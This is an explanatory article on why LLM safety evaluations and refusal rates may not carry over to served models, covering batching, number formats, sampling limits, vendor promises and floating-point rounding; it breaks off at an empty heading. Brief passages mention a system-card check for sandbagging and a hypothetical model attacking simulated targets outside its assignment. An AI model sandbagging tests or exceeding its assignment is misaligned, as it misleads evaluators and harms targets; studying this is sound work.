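# Do evaluations and behavioural guarantees for AI models survive changes in how the model is served?

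## From a request to an answer: what the interface shows and what it hides

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that continues text, one small piece at a time. Its output depends on its *weights*, billions of numbers that its developer sets during training. Before a release, the developer and sometimes outside testers run *evaluations*, in which they send the model a fixed set of prompts and measure how often it does something, such as refusing a harmful request. Users then reach the model on other machines, sometimes at another company, and often in a version that costs less to run. These changes can alter the model's answers even though its name stays the same.

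There are therefore two set-ups to compare, each consisting of weights, software, hardware and settings. The *reference set-up* is the one on which someone ran the evaluation, and the *served set-up* is the one that answers users' requests. The *serving stack* is the hardware and software that turn a request into an answer, and a caller sees very little of it. The *interface* is what the caller can see and set: the model name, the prompt, the sampling settings and the documentation. A *behavioural guarantee* is a stated claim about what the model will do, such as a refusal rate or a rule it follows.

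Following one request through the stack shows where the two set-ups can differ. Suppose a user of a chat application types "How do I open my neighbour's front door without a key?" and the model replies "I can't help with getting into someone else's home."

### What the caller sends

The application sends the provider the conversation and some settings. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of the company's programming interfaces, lists the model name, the messages, a cap on length, the amount of reasoning, stop strings, several sampling settings and a service tier. Anthropic's *Create a Message* similarly lists the model, the messages, a system prompt (standing instructions for the whole conversation), a token limit, stop sequences, a thinking setting, a service tier, a speed and a geographic region. Neither page has a field for the number format of the weights, the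 type of processor, or how many other requests the machine handles at once.

Some of these settings affect the serving stack, though the caller cannot see how. Anthropic's "fast" speed returns more tokens per second. OpenAI's service tier selects a "processing type", and the response includes the tier that handled the request, which may differ from the one requested. Both companies describe these settings in terms of speed, price or capacity. Only the operator knows whether the faster option uses the same arithmetic as the slower one.

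One field in OpenAI's response, `system_fingerprint`, identifies the backend configuration, and a caller could watch it for changes. OpenAI now marks it as deprecated, along with `seed`, the setting for requesting repeatable random choices.

### Routing and tokenising

A large service runs many copies of the model, and a router picks one for each request. Routers work from periodic snapshots of how busy each copy is, and *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026) notes that the load may have changed by the time the router acts on them. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes the rule used by vLLM, an open-source serving engine. Each copy's score is four times its number of waiting requests plus its number of running requests, and the router picks the copy with the lowest score. A copy with 3 requests waiting and 10 running scores 22, while one with 1 waiting and 15 running scores 19, so the second copy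 gets the request.

The same question sent a second later may go to a different machine in the pool. That machine may have a different generation of processor or, if the operator is halfway through an update, different software. The caller can choose at most a region or a tier.

The server then uses a tokeniser to turn the text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, each with a number in the model's fixed vocabulary. In a chat service, this step also uses a template to join the system prompt and the messages into one text and mark who wrote what. The caller writes the messages, but the operator supplies the tokeniser and, in most hosted services, the template. A mistake in either gives the model a different prompt from the one the evaluators used.

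### Sharing the machine with other requests

Serving one request at a time would waste the hardware, because the processor has to read all of the model's weights from memory to produce a single token. *GAUSS* (2026) describes processing many requests together as a *batch*, so that one reading of the weights produces a token for each request. Early systems kept each batch fixed until its longest answer was complete. Current systems use *continuous batching*, in which finished requests leave the batch and waiting ones join after each token step.

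The batch containing the neighbour's-door question therefore changes constantly. *LLM-Emu* (2026) lists the causes: requests arrive and finish, they differ in length, and their stored data grows. A 300-token answer takes about 300 steps, and the batch size can differ at each step.

Gordic explains that vLLM joins all the sequences in a batch into one long sequence and masks it so that each request draws only on its own tokens, not on the other requests. The size of the batch can still change the result slightly, because it affects the order in which the processor adds numbers and so how it rounds them. Batch size depends on other people's traffic, within limits that the operator chooses, and the caller can neither see nor control it.

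### Weights and number formats

Each step runs the batch through the model's weights, and the operator chooses how precisely to store those weights. Computers store them in *floating point*, which works like scientific notation, with an exponent for the scale and a *mantissa* for the significant digits. Three formats matter here.

| Format | Bits in total | Mantissa bits | Next number above 1 | Memory for 8 billion weights |
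|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 23 | about 1.00000012 | 32 GB |
| FP16 | 16 | 10 | about 1.00098 | 16 GB |
| BF16 | 16 | 7 | about 1.0078 | 16 GB |

BF16 has fewer mantissa bits than FP16 but a wider exponent range, the same as FP32's. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the loss of precision with the number 1.00012, which FP32 stores almost exactly but FP16 and BF16 both round to 1.

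*Quantisation* goes further and stores weights or cached values in fewer bits, often 8 or 4, which rounds them more coarsely. At 4 bits, the 8 billion weights in the table would need about 4 GB. A *build* is one specific version of a model's weights, such as a particular 4-bit copy. One model name can cover several builds, and the caller cannot tell from a chat request which one will process it.

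### Reading the prompt: prefill and the KV cache

The model first processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, a phase called *prefill*. In each layer, it computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, which the model uses when processing later tokens. The server stores them in the *KV cache* to avoid recomputing them.

Processing a very long prompt all at once would delay other users' answers, so the server may split it into pieces and process them between other requests' steps. With a cap of 8 tokens per step, an 18-token prompt takes three steps of 8, 8 and 2 tokens. Real caps are far larger, but the split still depends on the operator's settings and on what else is in the queue. Some operators also run prefill on one group of machines and generate the rest of the answer on another, sending the KV cache between them over the network.

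The server can also reuse work across requests. If many prompts begin with the same text, such as an application's system prompt, the server computes that part once. vLLM does this by default. It divides the prompt into blocks of 16 tokens and checks whether it has already stored each complete block. With a shared system prompt of 1,000 tokens, it can take 62 blocks (992 tokens) from the cache and compute only the last 8 tokens and the user's question.

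In the workload that *Vesta* (2026) analyses, 80.6% of requests take at least 90% of their prompt from the cache, while 8.3% take less than 5%. For the 80.6%, most of the model's input therefore consists of stored numbers that the server computed for an earlier request, in a different batch and possibly on a different machine.

Callers control some of the caching. OpenAI and Anthropic let them mark where a reusable stretch of prompt ends and set how long to keep it (Anthropic offers five minutes or an hour), and OpenAI reports how many prompt tokens came from the cache. The operator decides the rest, including the number format of the stored values, and has reason to save memory. A single request of 64,000 tokens fills 10 GB of cache on Hy3, the model in *Vesta*'s example, and storing each number in half as many bits would halve that. When the cache fills up, the server may also discard the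 data of a request that is still running and recompute it later, which the user notices as a pause at most.

### Writing the answer: logits, temperature and sampling

At the end of prefill the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, its *logit*. The server turns the logits into probabilities. If z_i is the logit of token i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is the *temperature*. Say that only two tokens are in play as the opening of the reply: "I", which leads to "I can't help", and "First", which leads to instructions. If the logit of "I" is higher by 1, then at T = 1 "I" has a probability of 73% and "First" has 27%. At T = 0.5 the split is 88% to 12%. As T approaches 0, all the probability goes to "I". Always choosing the most probable next token is *greedy decoding*, and callers ask for it by setting the temperature to 0. At any other temperature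 the server draws a token at random according to the probabilities. A further setting, `top_p`, confines the draw to the most probable tokens that together make up a given share.

Greedy decoding removes random sampling, but it is sensitive to near ties between tokens. Yuan and colleagues show two greedy runs of the same model on the same question that diverge at a single token. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the model chose "have" and continued from that word.

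Callers can no longer request greedy decoding from some current models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove `temperature` and `top_p` from a request unless the reasoning effort is `none`. GPT-6.1 Terra and two other models in the family support `none`, but GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship, does not. Anthropic's page for message requests does not list a temperature, and its reference page for the Ruby library marks `top_p` and `top_k`, which limits sampling to the k most probable tokens, as unsupported on models newer than Claude Opus 4.6. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, warns that it will ignore `temperature`, `top_p` and `top_k` for Claude Opus 4.7. A tester who sends temperature 0 through OpenRouter and misses the warning will mistake randomly sampled answers for greedy ones.

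So an outsider often cannot repeat a developer's greedy test through the public interface. Temperature 0 never guaranteed repeatable results either. An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation, from when callers could still set the temperature, warned that results at 0.0 would not be fully deterministic.

The caller can also change the logits directly. OpenAI's `logit_bias` adds a number to a chosen token's logit before sampling, and a value of −100 in effect bans the token. Output formats can work similarly. In Gordic's toy example, the caller allows only the answers "Positive" and "Negative", and the server sets the logits of all other tokens to minus infinity. The model then cannot write a refusal, even if its weights favour one, so a refusal rate measured in free-form chat is weak evidence of how it will respond to such a request.

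The server appends the chosen token to the text, stores its key and value in the cache, and runs the model again to get the next one. This phase, called *decode*, continues until the model produces a token that marks the end, the answer reaches its length limit, or a stop string appears. The server then converts the tokens back into text and returns it with details such as the reason for stopping and the number of tokens. In an evaluation, if a tester cuts answers off after 50 tokens, an answer that opens with a refusal and then supplies the instructions anyway will count as a refusal.

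### Stating the question exactly

Let s stand for a set-up, and let p_s(y|x) be the probability that set-up s returns the answer y to the prompt x. Since the model writes token by token, this probability is a product:

p_s(y|x) = p_s(y_1|x) × p_s(y_2|x, y_1) × … × p_s(y_n|x, y_1, …, y_{n−1})

A change in one early factor therefore affects every answer that begins that way.

The same request can produce different answers even under greedy decoding, where one would expect a single answer with probability 1. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI laboratory Thinking Machines asked the open model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The variation came from batch size, which changes with server traffic. So p_s must account for traffic as well as the weights and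 the settings, and an evaluation run on an otherwise idle machine samples from a different distribution than one run at a busy hour.

To get from answers to behaviour, fix a set of n prompts and a judge that labels each answer, for example as refused or complied. Let r_s(x) be the probability that an answer to x gets the label of interest. The expected rate over the whole set is

R(s) = (1/n) Σ_x r_s(x)

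An evaluation estimates R(reference). Users meet R(served). The published figure can miss what users meet for two reasons, which add up:

R(served) − estimate = [R(served) − R(reference)] + [R(reference) − estimate]

The second bracket is sampling error. With one answer to each of 500 prompts and a refusal rate of 98%, the standard error is about 0.6 percentage points. The first bracket is the effect of changing the set-up, and collecting more data on the reference side will not shrink it. Both sides of the comparison use the same prompts. Real users also ask things that no test set contains, but that problem would exist even if the serving stack never changed.

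"The guarantee holds" can then mean four things.

*Identical text* means that the served set-up returns the same answer as the reference set-up, token for token. This requirement makes sense only if both set-ups use greedy decoding or the same controlled random draws.

The served model gives *the same distribution of answers* as the reference if p_served(y|x) = p_reference(y|x) for every prompt x and every answer y. Individual answers may still differ, as two draws from one distribution can. Half the sum of the absolute differences, d(x) = ½ Σ_y |p_served(y|x) − p_reference(y|x)|, measures how far apart the two distributions are on prompt x. If d(x) is at most 0.01 for every prompt, no rate that a judge computes from the answers can change by more than one percentage point. This holds for every behaviour, including those that nobody thought to test.

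The served model has *the same rate within a stated margin* as the reference if |R(served) − R(reference)| ≤ m, where R is the average rate of one behaviour on one set of prompts and m is the margin. The distributions may still differ considerably, since only the difference in averages is limited.

*No violation on any prompt.* Here r counts violations, and the claim is that r_served(x) = 0 for every x in the set. This is very hard to satisfy literally, because the formula for p_i gives every token some probability, so with unrestricted sampling every forbidden answer has some probability too, however small. A workable version sets a ceiling, such as r_served(x) ≤ 0.01. A tester still needs about 300 answers to a single prompt, all without a violation, to claim this with 95% confidence.

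Suppose that after a change of hardware the model answers the request about the neighbour's door with "I can't help you enter a home that isn't yours." The text has changed, so any check for identical text fails, but the judge still records a refusal and the refusal rate stays the same. The Feynman test is similar. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

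Behaviour can also change while the rate stays the same. For example, a hypothetical test might collect one greedy answer to each of 1,000 harmful prompts in both set-ups.

| | Served: refused | Served: complied |
|---|---|---|
| Reference: refused | 965 | 15 |
| Reference: complied | 15 | 5 |

Both set-ups refuse 980 prompts, or 98%, so the *shift*, the net change in the refusal rate, is zero. But 30 prompts get different labels in the two set-ups. Each of these is a *flip*, and the share of prompts that flip, here 3%, is the *churn*.

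Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 prompts ask for help making a nerve agent, and that the developer has stated that the model never gives such help. The reference set-up refused all 50. The served one complies with one of them, but it also refuses to explain the neighbour's lock, which the reference set-up had explained. The refusal rate is so still 98%, even though the developer's statement is false. Without the extra refusal, the rate would have fallen by 0.1 percentage points, which is well within the sampling error of a test this size.

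## What developers, hosts and rules promise about the served model

The developer in the last example said that the model never helps with nerve agents. Companies are rarely that definite about the models they serve. Their promises appear in developer documentation, incident reports, system cards and voluntary codes. Most are about the weights or the company's intentions, and few are about the answers users receive.

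### Version names

Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* contains the firmest promise about weights. Each model ID, such as `claude-opus-5`, refers to one fixed *snapshot*, a saved copy of the weights, for as long as the ID exists. An updated version gets a new ID. The promise does not cover the short aliases for some older models, such as `claude-sonnet-4-5`, which points to the most recent dated snapshot of that version.

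Google makes a less firm promise, telling developers that its stable Gemini models "usually don't change" without explaining when they might. Model names ending in `latest` switch to a new model with each release, after two weeks' notice by email.

OpenAI advises developers to use pinned model versions and run their own evaluations, because behaviour can change between snapshots. With the newest models, it is hard to be sure that a version is pinned. OpenAI's reference page lists a dated version of GPT-5.5, `gpt-5.5-2026-04-23`, but only undated names for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. At least one undated name, `gpt-5.6`, is an alias for `gpt-5.6-sol`, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. The others may each stand for a single fixed snapshot, as undated names do at Anthropic, but OpenAI does not promise this on the reference page.

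A fixed model name may not rule out every form of quantisation. Read literally, Anthropic's promise rules out replacing a 16-bit original with a 4-bit copy, because the copy contains different numbers. But an operator can leave the weights alone and store the KV cache in fewer bits, or do some of the arithmetic at lower precision. It could also round the weights while loading them from an unchanged file. Anthropic does not define "fixed", so it is unclear whether the weights would then still qualify.

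The most specific statement about number formats came from Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI, who wrote in June 2025 that the newly cheaper o3 model was not quantised and had the same weights as before. Willison (2025) quotes him as adding that OpenAI never silently changes models in its API, with the explicit exception of `chatgpt-4o-latest`, and would give a changed model a new name. His statement about o3 is clear, but it covers one model at one time, and the documentation has no equivalent for the models OpenAI sells now.

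### What can change under the same name

Anthropic distinguishes a model's weights from the serving infrastructure, which can change. That infrastructure includes the request router, the sampling logic and the safety classifiers, which are separate systems that screen for harmful content. Anthropic says updates to these occasionally cause "minor differences" in behaviour, but doesn't quantify "minor". It tells developers that such an update is the most likely explanation if a stable model starts to behave unexpectedly. On the same page, it promises not to update the "weights or configuration" of an existing ID, so "configuration" must mean something narrower there than the whole served set-up.

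In 2025, Anthropic told developers that models with the same snapshot date were identical across all platforms and did not change, so developers could rely on stable performance in different environments. The current wording is weaker, and more accurate for a company that serves its models on several kinds of processor.

The classifiers matter most for refusals. Suppose a model refuses 95% of a set of harmful prompts by itself and a classifier blocks most of the rest, so users get harmful answers to 1% of the prompts. If the operator loosens the classifier because it has blocked too many harmless chemistry questions, that 1% could rise to 3% even though the model's weights, name and number format haven't changed. A tester can sometimes tell the two safeguards apart. OpenAI's responses include a reason for stopping, and `content_filter` means the company's filters flagged and removed content.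 Counting those cases separately shows how much of a refusal rate depends on the filters.

None of the companies promises identical text. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* offers "(mostly) deterministic" outputs to callers who fix the seed and all other settings, and warns that OpenAI's changes to model configurations can affect them. Google Cloud likewise promises only a best effort to repeat outputs when the seed is fixed. Its Japanese page on generation settings, *コンテンツ生成パラメータ*, adds that outputs can still vary slightly at temperature 0.

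OpenAI showed the limits of a fixed seed in a small test in *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023). It sent GPT-3.5 Turbo the same request for a news item about a journey to Mars five times, with the same seed and temperature 0. All five responses had the same `system_fingerprint`, but they contained four different texts. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models, says some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint match, and is more likely in longer answers.

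OpenAI's fingerprint is still the closest that any of the three developers has come to identifying the served set-up. OpenAI said in 2023 that it represented the combination of weights, infrastructure and other configuration, and that the company might update the numerical configuration of its servers a few times a year. Callers who saw a new fingerprint knew to repeat their tests, but could not tell what had changed. The field is now deprecated, so callers can no longer rely on it. The documentation on versions and settings from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google does not state the number format of the served weights, any quantisation, or the processor that handles a request.

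### Anthropic's statement on quality and load

In September 2025, after three faults had made some of Claude's answers worse, Anthropic made an unusually direct statement in *A postmortem of three recent issues*: "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load."

Anthropic's promise comes closest to guaranteeing that a behaviour will occur at the same rate within a stated margin, but it specifies no behaviour, set of prompts or margin. A tester who found that refusals fell from 98% to 97% every evening could not say whether Anthropic had broken it. The promise does not guarantee identical text, and the Feynman test showed that busier servers can change an answer's wording without reducing its quality. It also does not guarantee the same distribution of answers or rule out violations on particular prompts.

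The sentence rules out only certain reasons for lowering quality, such as busy servers. The faults did not contradict it, since nobody introduced them to save capacity. A permanent switch to a cheaper number format would not contradict it either, because the format would also be used when demand was low. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, contains a similarly limited promise. The post describes changes to default settings and instructions that had made the company's coding product worse while the programming interface was unaffected, and in it the company writes that it never intentionally degrades its models. Because this promise is about intentions, it can be sincere even when the product has changed for users.

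In the 2025 postmortem, Anthropic also states an aim about outcomes. It wants users to get answers of the same quality whether Claude runs on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's graphics processors or Google's TPUs. Anthropic describes "strict equivalence standards" for the different implementations but does not specify in the post what they require. If they set a maximum difference in refusal rate between two kinds of chip, publishing that number would turn the aim into a guarantee that others could check.

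In the post, Anthropic also discloses a number format that the documentation omits. Claude's next-token probabilities were computed in BF16, and Anthropic moved some operations to FP32 as part of the repairs. Anthropic notes that, after the change to the sampling code, slightly different tokens might fall inside the `top_p` limit, and that in rare cases users might want to adjust that setting. The repair therefore made the served model more faithful but also slightly different from the one customers had tuned their applications to.

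Anthropic announced that it would continuously run quality evaluations on its production systems. This is the part of the post most relevant to whether evaluation results carry over, because these evaluations measure R(served) directly. Customers would learn more if Anthropic also published the results.

### What system cards identify

A *system card* is the report a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, risks and safeguards. Many published refusal rates come from system cards, so the set-up used to measure them matters.

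Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the two are the same model in two configurations. Fable is for general use and has additional safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, so readers who see different results for the two know to check the safeguards. In the changelog of the card for their predecessors, Anthropic (2026) notes that some of the concerns the card reports apply to a prior version of the safeguards. Anthropic also corrects the card's account of one benchmark, which had described a grading change that was not yet part of the published runs.

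System cards are less consistent about which weights a result belongs to. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi quotes that model's system card on a check for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts at random from a mixture that included two partly trained snapshots as well as the final one. Pooling is reasonable for finding any sign of sandbagging during training, but the result is weaker evidence about the released model than 1,000 transcripts from the final snapshot would be. Suppose that 300 of the transcripts came from the final snapshot and that none of the 1,000 showed sandbagging. The 95% upper limit on the final snapshot's sandbagging rate would then be about 1%, compared with about 0.3% if all 1,000 had come from it.

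Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes its tests as "pre-deployment evaluations", which doesn't specify whether they ran on production servers. The card also relies partly on Anthropic's earlier judgement that Claude Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk. Anthropic argues that Opus 5 is no more capable overall and shows no new concerning properties. A similar argument could extend a test result to new hardware or a new number format, but it would need comparisons that found no relevant difference. None of the passages discussed here reports a test on the production set-up or names the number format or hardware used.

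### Rules and standards

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can sign to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most advanced models, signatories should match their evaluations to the context in which they expect people to use the model. The chapter's examples are scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it work in many steps) and access to tools. A developer that tests a bare model and then sells it as an agent with a web browser would fall short of this. Testing in BF16 and serving in 8 bits might still comply, since the examples concern what the model can do and use, not how the server computes its answers.

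Signatories to the code also commit to updating their report on a model when its capabilities or propensities change materially. Quantising the model could require such an update. But the developer has to compare the quantised build with the original to find out whether the change is material, and a developer that assumes quantisation is harmless may never do so.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework*, published in 2023, calls for organisations to demonstrate a system's performance under conditions similar to those of its deployment and to monitor the system in production. This supports testing the served set-up, but it sets no numerical margin for differences, so each organisation must decide whether conditions are still similar when the chip or batch size changes.

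### Declared differences

Evaluators often test a model in a set-up that ordinary users do not get, which is fine if they disclose it. Suppose a government institute tests a model with the developer's cybersecurity classifiers switched off, and the model attacks simulated targets outside its assignment in 30% of runs. This figure shows what the classifiers have to catch, but it does not predict how often users would see such attacks, because users get the model with the classifiers on.

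The same goes for the *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test. Suppose a model scores 60% on a set of interactive puzzles with the testers' standard harness, and 95% with one that uses the developer's own features for managing the model's context. If the testers published only one score and didn't name the harness, readers could misjudge by 35 percentage points how well the model would do with their own software.

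A harness changes what the model sees at each step, so its effect on scores doesn't indicate how much rounding errors would affect them. The comparison is useful here because it shows why labelling matters. A developer who knows which harness produced each score can use the score from the harness most like their own application. But if a provider changes the number format without saying so, the same developer has no reason to suspect that the published score came from a different set-up.

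### Naming the configuration or promising the outcome

One view is that a behavioural guarantee should name the configuration it was tested on. This would help researchers. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, users ask for dated snapshots of GPT-5's chat model so that its behaviour does not change "out from under published results". They do not ask for the model's hidden instructions, which could stay private as long as they stayed fixed. Naming the configuration also covers behaviour that nobody has measured, because if the set-up has not changed, there is no reason to expect a new failure in, say, Welsh or very long conversations.

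Providers have good reasons to resist a promise that ties them to one configuration. Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chips to get enough capacity in enough places, and a guarantee limited to one of them would cover only part of its traffic. Providers also need the freedom to repair faults quickly. Most customers could do little with a list of number formats and software versions, because they could not work out from it whether the model still refuses what it should. On this view, a provider should promise an outcome, such as a refusal rate, and choose how to achieve it.

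Outcome promises cover only what the provider measures. In the 2025 incident, Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the degradation that users were reporting. An average can also hide a serious failure. In the nerve-agent example, a promise to keep the refusal rate on the 1,000 prompts within one percentage point would allow ten more harmful answers, and all ten could be about nerve agents. An outcome promise therefore needs separate limits for the most dangerous categories, as well as a stated set of prompts, a margin and a schedule for repeating the test on the production servers.

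The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a provider can name a configuration without freezing or revealing it. OpenAI's five answers about Mars carried the label `fp_772e8125bb`, which revealed nothing about the company's chips or number formats and left OpenAI free to change both. A provider could publish such a label with each refusal rate and return the current label with every answer. If the two labels differed, customers would know that the published rate came from an earlier set-up, and they could ask for a new test or run their own.

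## How rounding, batch size and hardware change an answer

Moving a model to another chip can change its logits even if the weights and the prompt stay the same. Processors round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers, which can differ between chips. In exact arithmetic, the move would have no effect.

### Why the order of addition matters

Yuan and colleagues give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in BF16. The exact total is 1.0043, which BF16 cannot store. The nearest numbers it can store are 1 and about 1.0078, so the processor rounds a result between them down to 1 if it is below the midpoint, about 1.0039, and up to 1.0078 if it is above.

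If the processor adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043. Adding 1.0 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. If it starts with 0.0016 + 1.0, it gets 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1, so neither small number affects the total. FP32 numbers are much closer together, so in that format both orders give the same result, about 1.0043.

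Ordinary addition is *associative*, meaning that (a + b) + c always equals a + (b + c), but floating-point addition is not, even in FP32. When Yuan and colleagues added 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in two different orders, the totals differed by about 0.001 in BF16 and about 0.000000015 in FP32. With more terms, there are more possible totals. Thinking Machines added eight numbers, whose true sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results.

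Running a language model consists mostly of such sums. The main operation in every layer is matrix multiplication, and each number it produces is a sum of products, often thousands.

### What changes the order

Most large models run on graphics processing units (*GPUs*), whose many cores calculate at the same time. *IsoMoE* (2026) notes that batch size and the number and type of GPUs should affect only a model's speed, but all three can change its output, even under greedy decoding.

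Batch size can affect rounding because it changes how the software divides the work. A *kernel* is a small program that carries out one operation on the GPU. With a large batch, a matrix-multiplication kernel can give each core its own block of results, and the core computes each sum in that block from start to finish. With a small batch, there may be fewer blocks than cores. In an example from Thinking Machines, a result with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns makes only 64 blocks of 128 by 128, too few to keep a modern GPU busy. The kernel may then split each sum between several cores and add their partial totals at the end. This groups the additions differently, as in the BF16 example, so the rounding changes.

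The kernel may also switch to different machine instructions. GPUs have circuits for matrix multiplication, called *tensor cores*, which process blocks of fixed sizes. A small batch would leave most of a large block empty, so the fastest kernels for small batches use instructions for smaller blocks. For a single request, they often don't use the tensor cores at all. Different instructions can add the products in different orders.

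Thinking Machines multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as one of 2,048 rows. The row and the matrix were identical both times, so the two results should have been the same, but the largest difference between them was 1,669. The example exaggerates the problem because it adds products of about a million, positive and negative, that nearly cancel. A kernel has *batch invariance* if a request's numerical result does not depend on which or how many other requests the kernel processes with it. Ordinary kernels do not have this property.

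The number of GPUs has a similar effect. When an operator splits a model across several GPUs, each can compute part of a sum before the system combines the parts. Using four GPUs instead of two therefore groups the same terms differently.

Different types of GPU may round differently even when they add the same numbers in the same order. Researchers have had to work out much of this by testing the chips with carefully chosen inputs. Valpey, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication*, built a formal model of three generations of Nvidia's tensor cores and found that rounding mode, precision and order of addition determine how they behave. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) extends this work to the tensor cores of eleven GPUs. The V100, the first GPU with tensor cores, lines up the products by size before adding them and cuts off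 any digits that do not fit. In one test, two products were so small that all their digits were cut off, and the chip returned exactly 2.25, as if they had been zero. *Hawkeye* (2026) found that the later Ampere generation also cuts off digits this way, and that it adds the products in groups.

An operator can change the order of addition by switching kernels, even if the hardware and traffic stay the same. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, compared two libraries for *attention*, the step in which each token draws on the keys and values of earlier ones. On 256 school-level maths problems, with greedy decoding and one version of vLLM, switching from FlashAttention to FlashInfer changed the text of 55% of Qwen3-8B's answers. It changed 39% of a Llama model's answers and 43% of a Mistral model's, both with a shorter limit on answer length. Repeated runs with the same library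 differed less than 1% of the time, so the switch caused nearly all of the changes. Qwen3-8B scored 90.2% with one library and 92.6% with the other, but this difference of six questions is too small to show that either library is better.

### Server traffic or racing threads?

A common explanation for varying answers at temperature 0 was that the GPU's cores finish in an unpredictable order. If each core adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, using an operation called an *atomic add*, the order of addition can vary from run to run even if nothing else changes. Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order to thread scheduling, and Thinking Machines quotes their paper as an example of this account. After reading Thinking Machines' post in September 2025, Willison wrote that he had believed it too.

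The explanation failed a simple test by Thinking Machines, which multiplied the same two BF16 matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got bit-for-bit identical outputs. The cores were working concurrently and rounding their results, so if races between them caused the variation, the outputs should have differed.

The matrix-multiplication kernel doesn't use atomic adds, so the variation did not appear. A model generating text typically performs no atomic adds. Often there are enough separate sums to give each core its own, and where a kernel does split a sum, it can combine the partial totals in a fixed order with little loss of speed.

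A server that receives exactly the same requests in exactly the same batches will return the same answers, but users cannot control the batches. Batch size depends on traffic, and it determines how the kernels split their sums and therefore the logits, so the answers look random to the user. Thinking Machines adds that this also happens on CPUs and Google's TPUs, because it does not depend on anything specific to GPUs.

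In the Feynman test, the ordinary kernels produced 80 different texts. When Thinking Machines replaced them with slower batch-invariant kernels and kept the model, prompt and settings the same, all 1,000 answers were identical. The dependence on batch size must therefore have caused the variation in this test.

That is strong evidence for one prompt on one model and one serving engine, but other systems may have further sources of variation. Thinking Machines acknowledges that some GPU kernels give different results from run to run. In Verma's control runs, a little under 1% of the texts differed even though the attention library was the same, and Verma did not trace the cause.

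Changing the batch size also does not always change the text. Verma ran one prompt through Qwen3-8B alone, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 identical prompts, and in a batch with 127 other requests. Only the batch of 8 produced a different text, starting at token 58. When Verma later repeated the sweep five times, Qwen3-8B gave the same text every time. For most prompts and batch sizes, the rounding differences may be too small to change a token.

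### From a rounding error to a different text

Under greedy decoding, a rounding difference changes the text only if it changes which token has the highest logit. This requires two tokens to be nearly tied, as "know" and "have" were in Yuan and colleagues' example.

The percentages in that example show how little had to change. At temperature 1, the ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, so in the run that chose "know", its logit was ahead by

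ln(49.75 / 43.91) ≈ 0.125

In the run that chose "have", the difference was almost exactly zero. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so if the logits were in that range, the whole change is one rounding step. The next three tokens on the list were the same distance from "have" in both runs, which suggests only the logit for "know" moved.

Once the model produces a different word, the probabilities of all later words depend on it, so the two answers may diverge further even if no more rounding differences occur. They may also stay close in meaning, as the two versions of Feynman's birthplace do.

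Most tokens are not near a tie. After "Feynman was born on May 11," the model is almost certain to continue with "1918", and a tiny change in the logits makes no practical difference. For a choice between two tokens, if the more likely one has probability p, a small change δ in the difference between their logits changes p by roughly

p(1 − p) × δ

With δ = 0.125, a probability of 50% moves by about 3 percentage points, but a probability of 99% moves by only about 0.12.

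Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured this pattern in *Beyond Reproducibility*. They ran four models of 8 to 12 billion weights in BF16 on three Nvidia GPUs and one Huawei chip. They repeated each test 50 times, with other questions filling the batch, and recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step. The logits varied by similar amounts for likely and unlikely tokens, but the probabilities varied noticeably only when they were between about 0.1 and 0.9. About 90% of the recorded probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, while roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%.

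Fu and colleagues conclude that a tester may be able to estimate how easily an answer changes from a single run, by counting near ties, the tokens where the model's top two candidates had almost the same probability. They also found similar variation in all four models and on all four chips, so a model whose answers change more often than another's probably has more near ties or writes longer answers.

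A more precise number format makes the errors smaller. Yuan and colleagues measured how much the probability of the chosen token varied between set-ups before the texts diverged. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length before answering, the average standard deviation on a set of 500 maths problems was just under 0.4 percentage points in BF16 and about 0.05 in FP16. FP16 has three more mantissa bits than BF16, which should make rounding errors eight times smaller, and the measured variation was about seven times smaller.

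But moving from BF16 to FP16 also changes the answers. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared the two formats on identical hardware, using six models of up to 7 billion weights. The two formats produced different texts for 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and benchmark. An operator who switches to FP16 for its smaller rounding errors should expect many answers to differ from those in a BF16 evaluation.

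### Why long answers diverge more often

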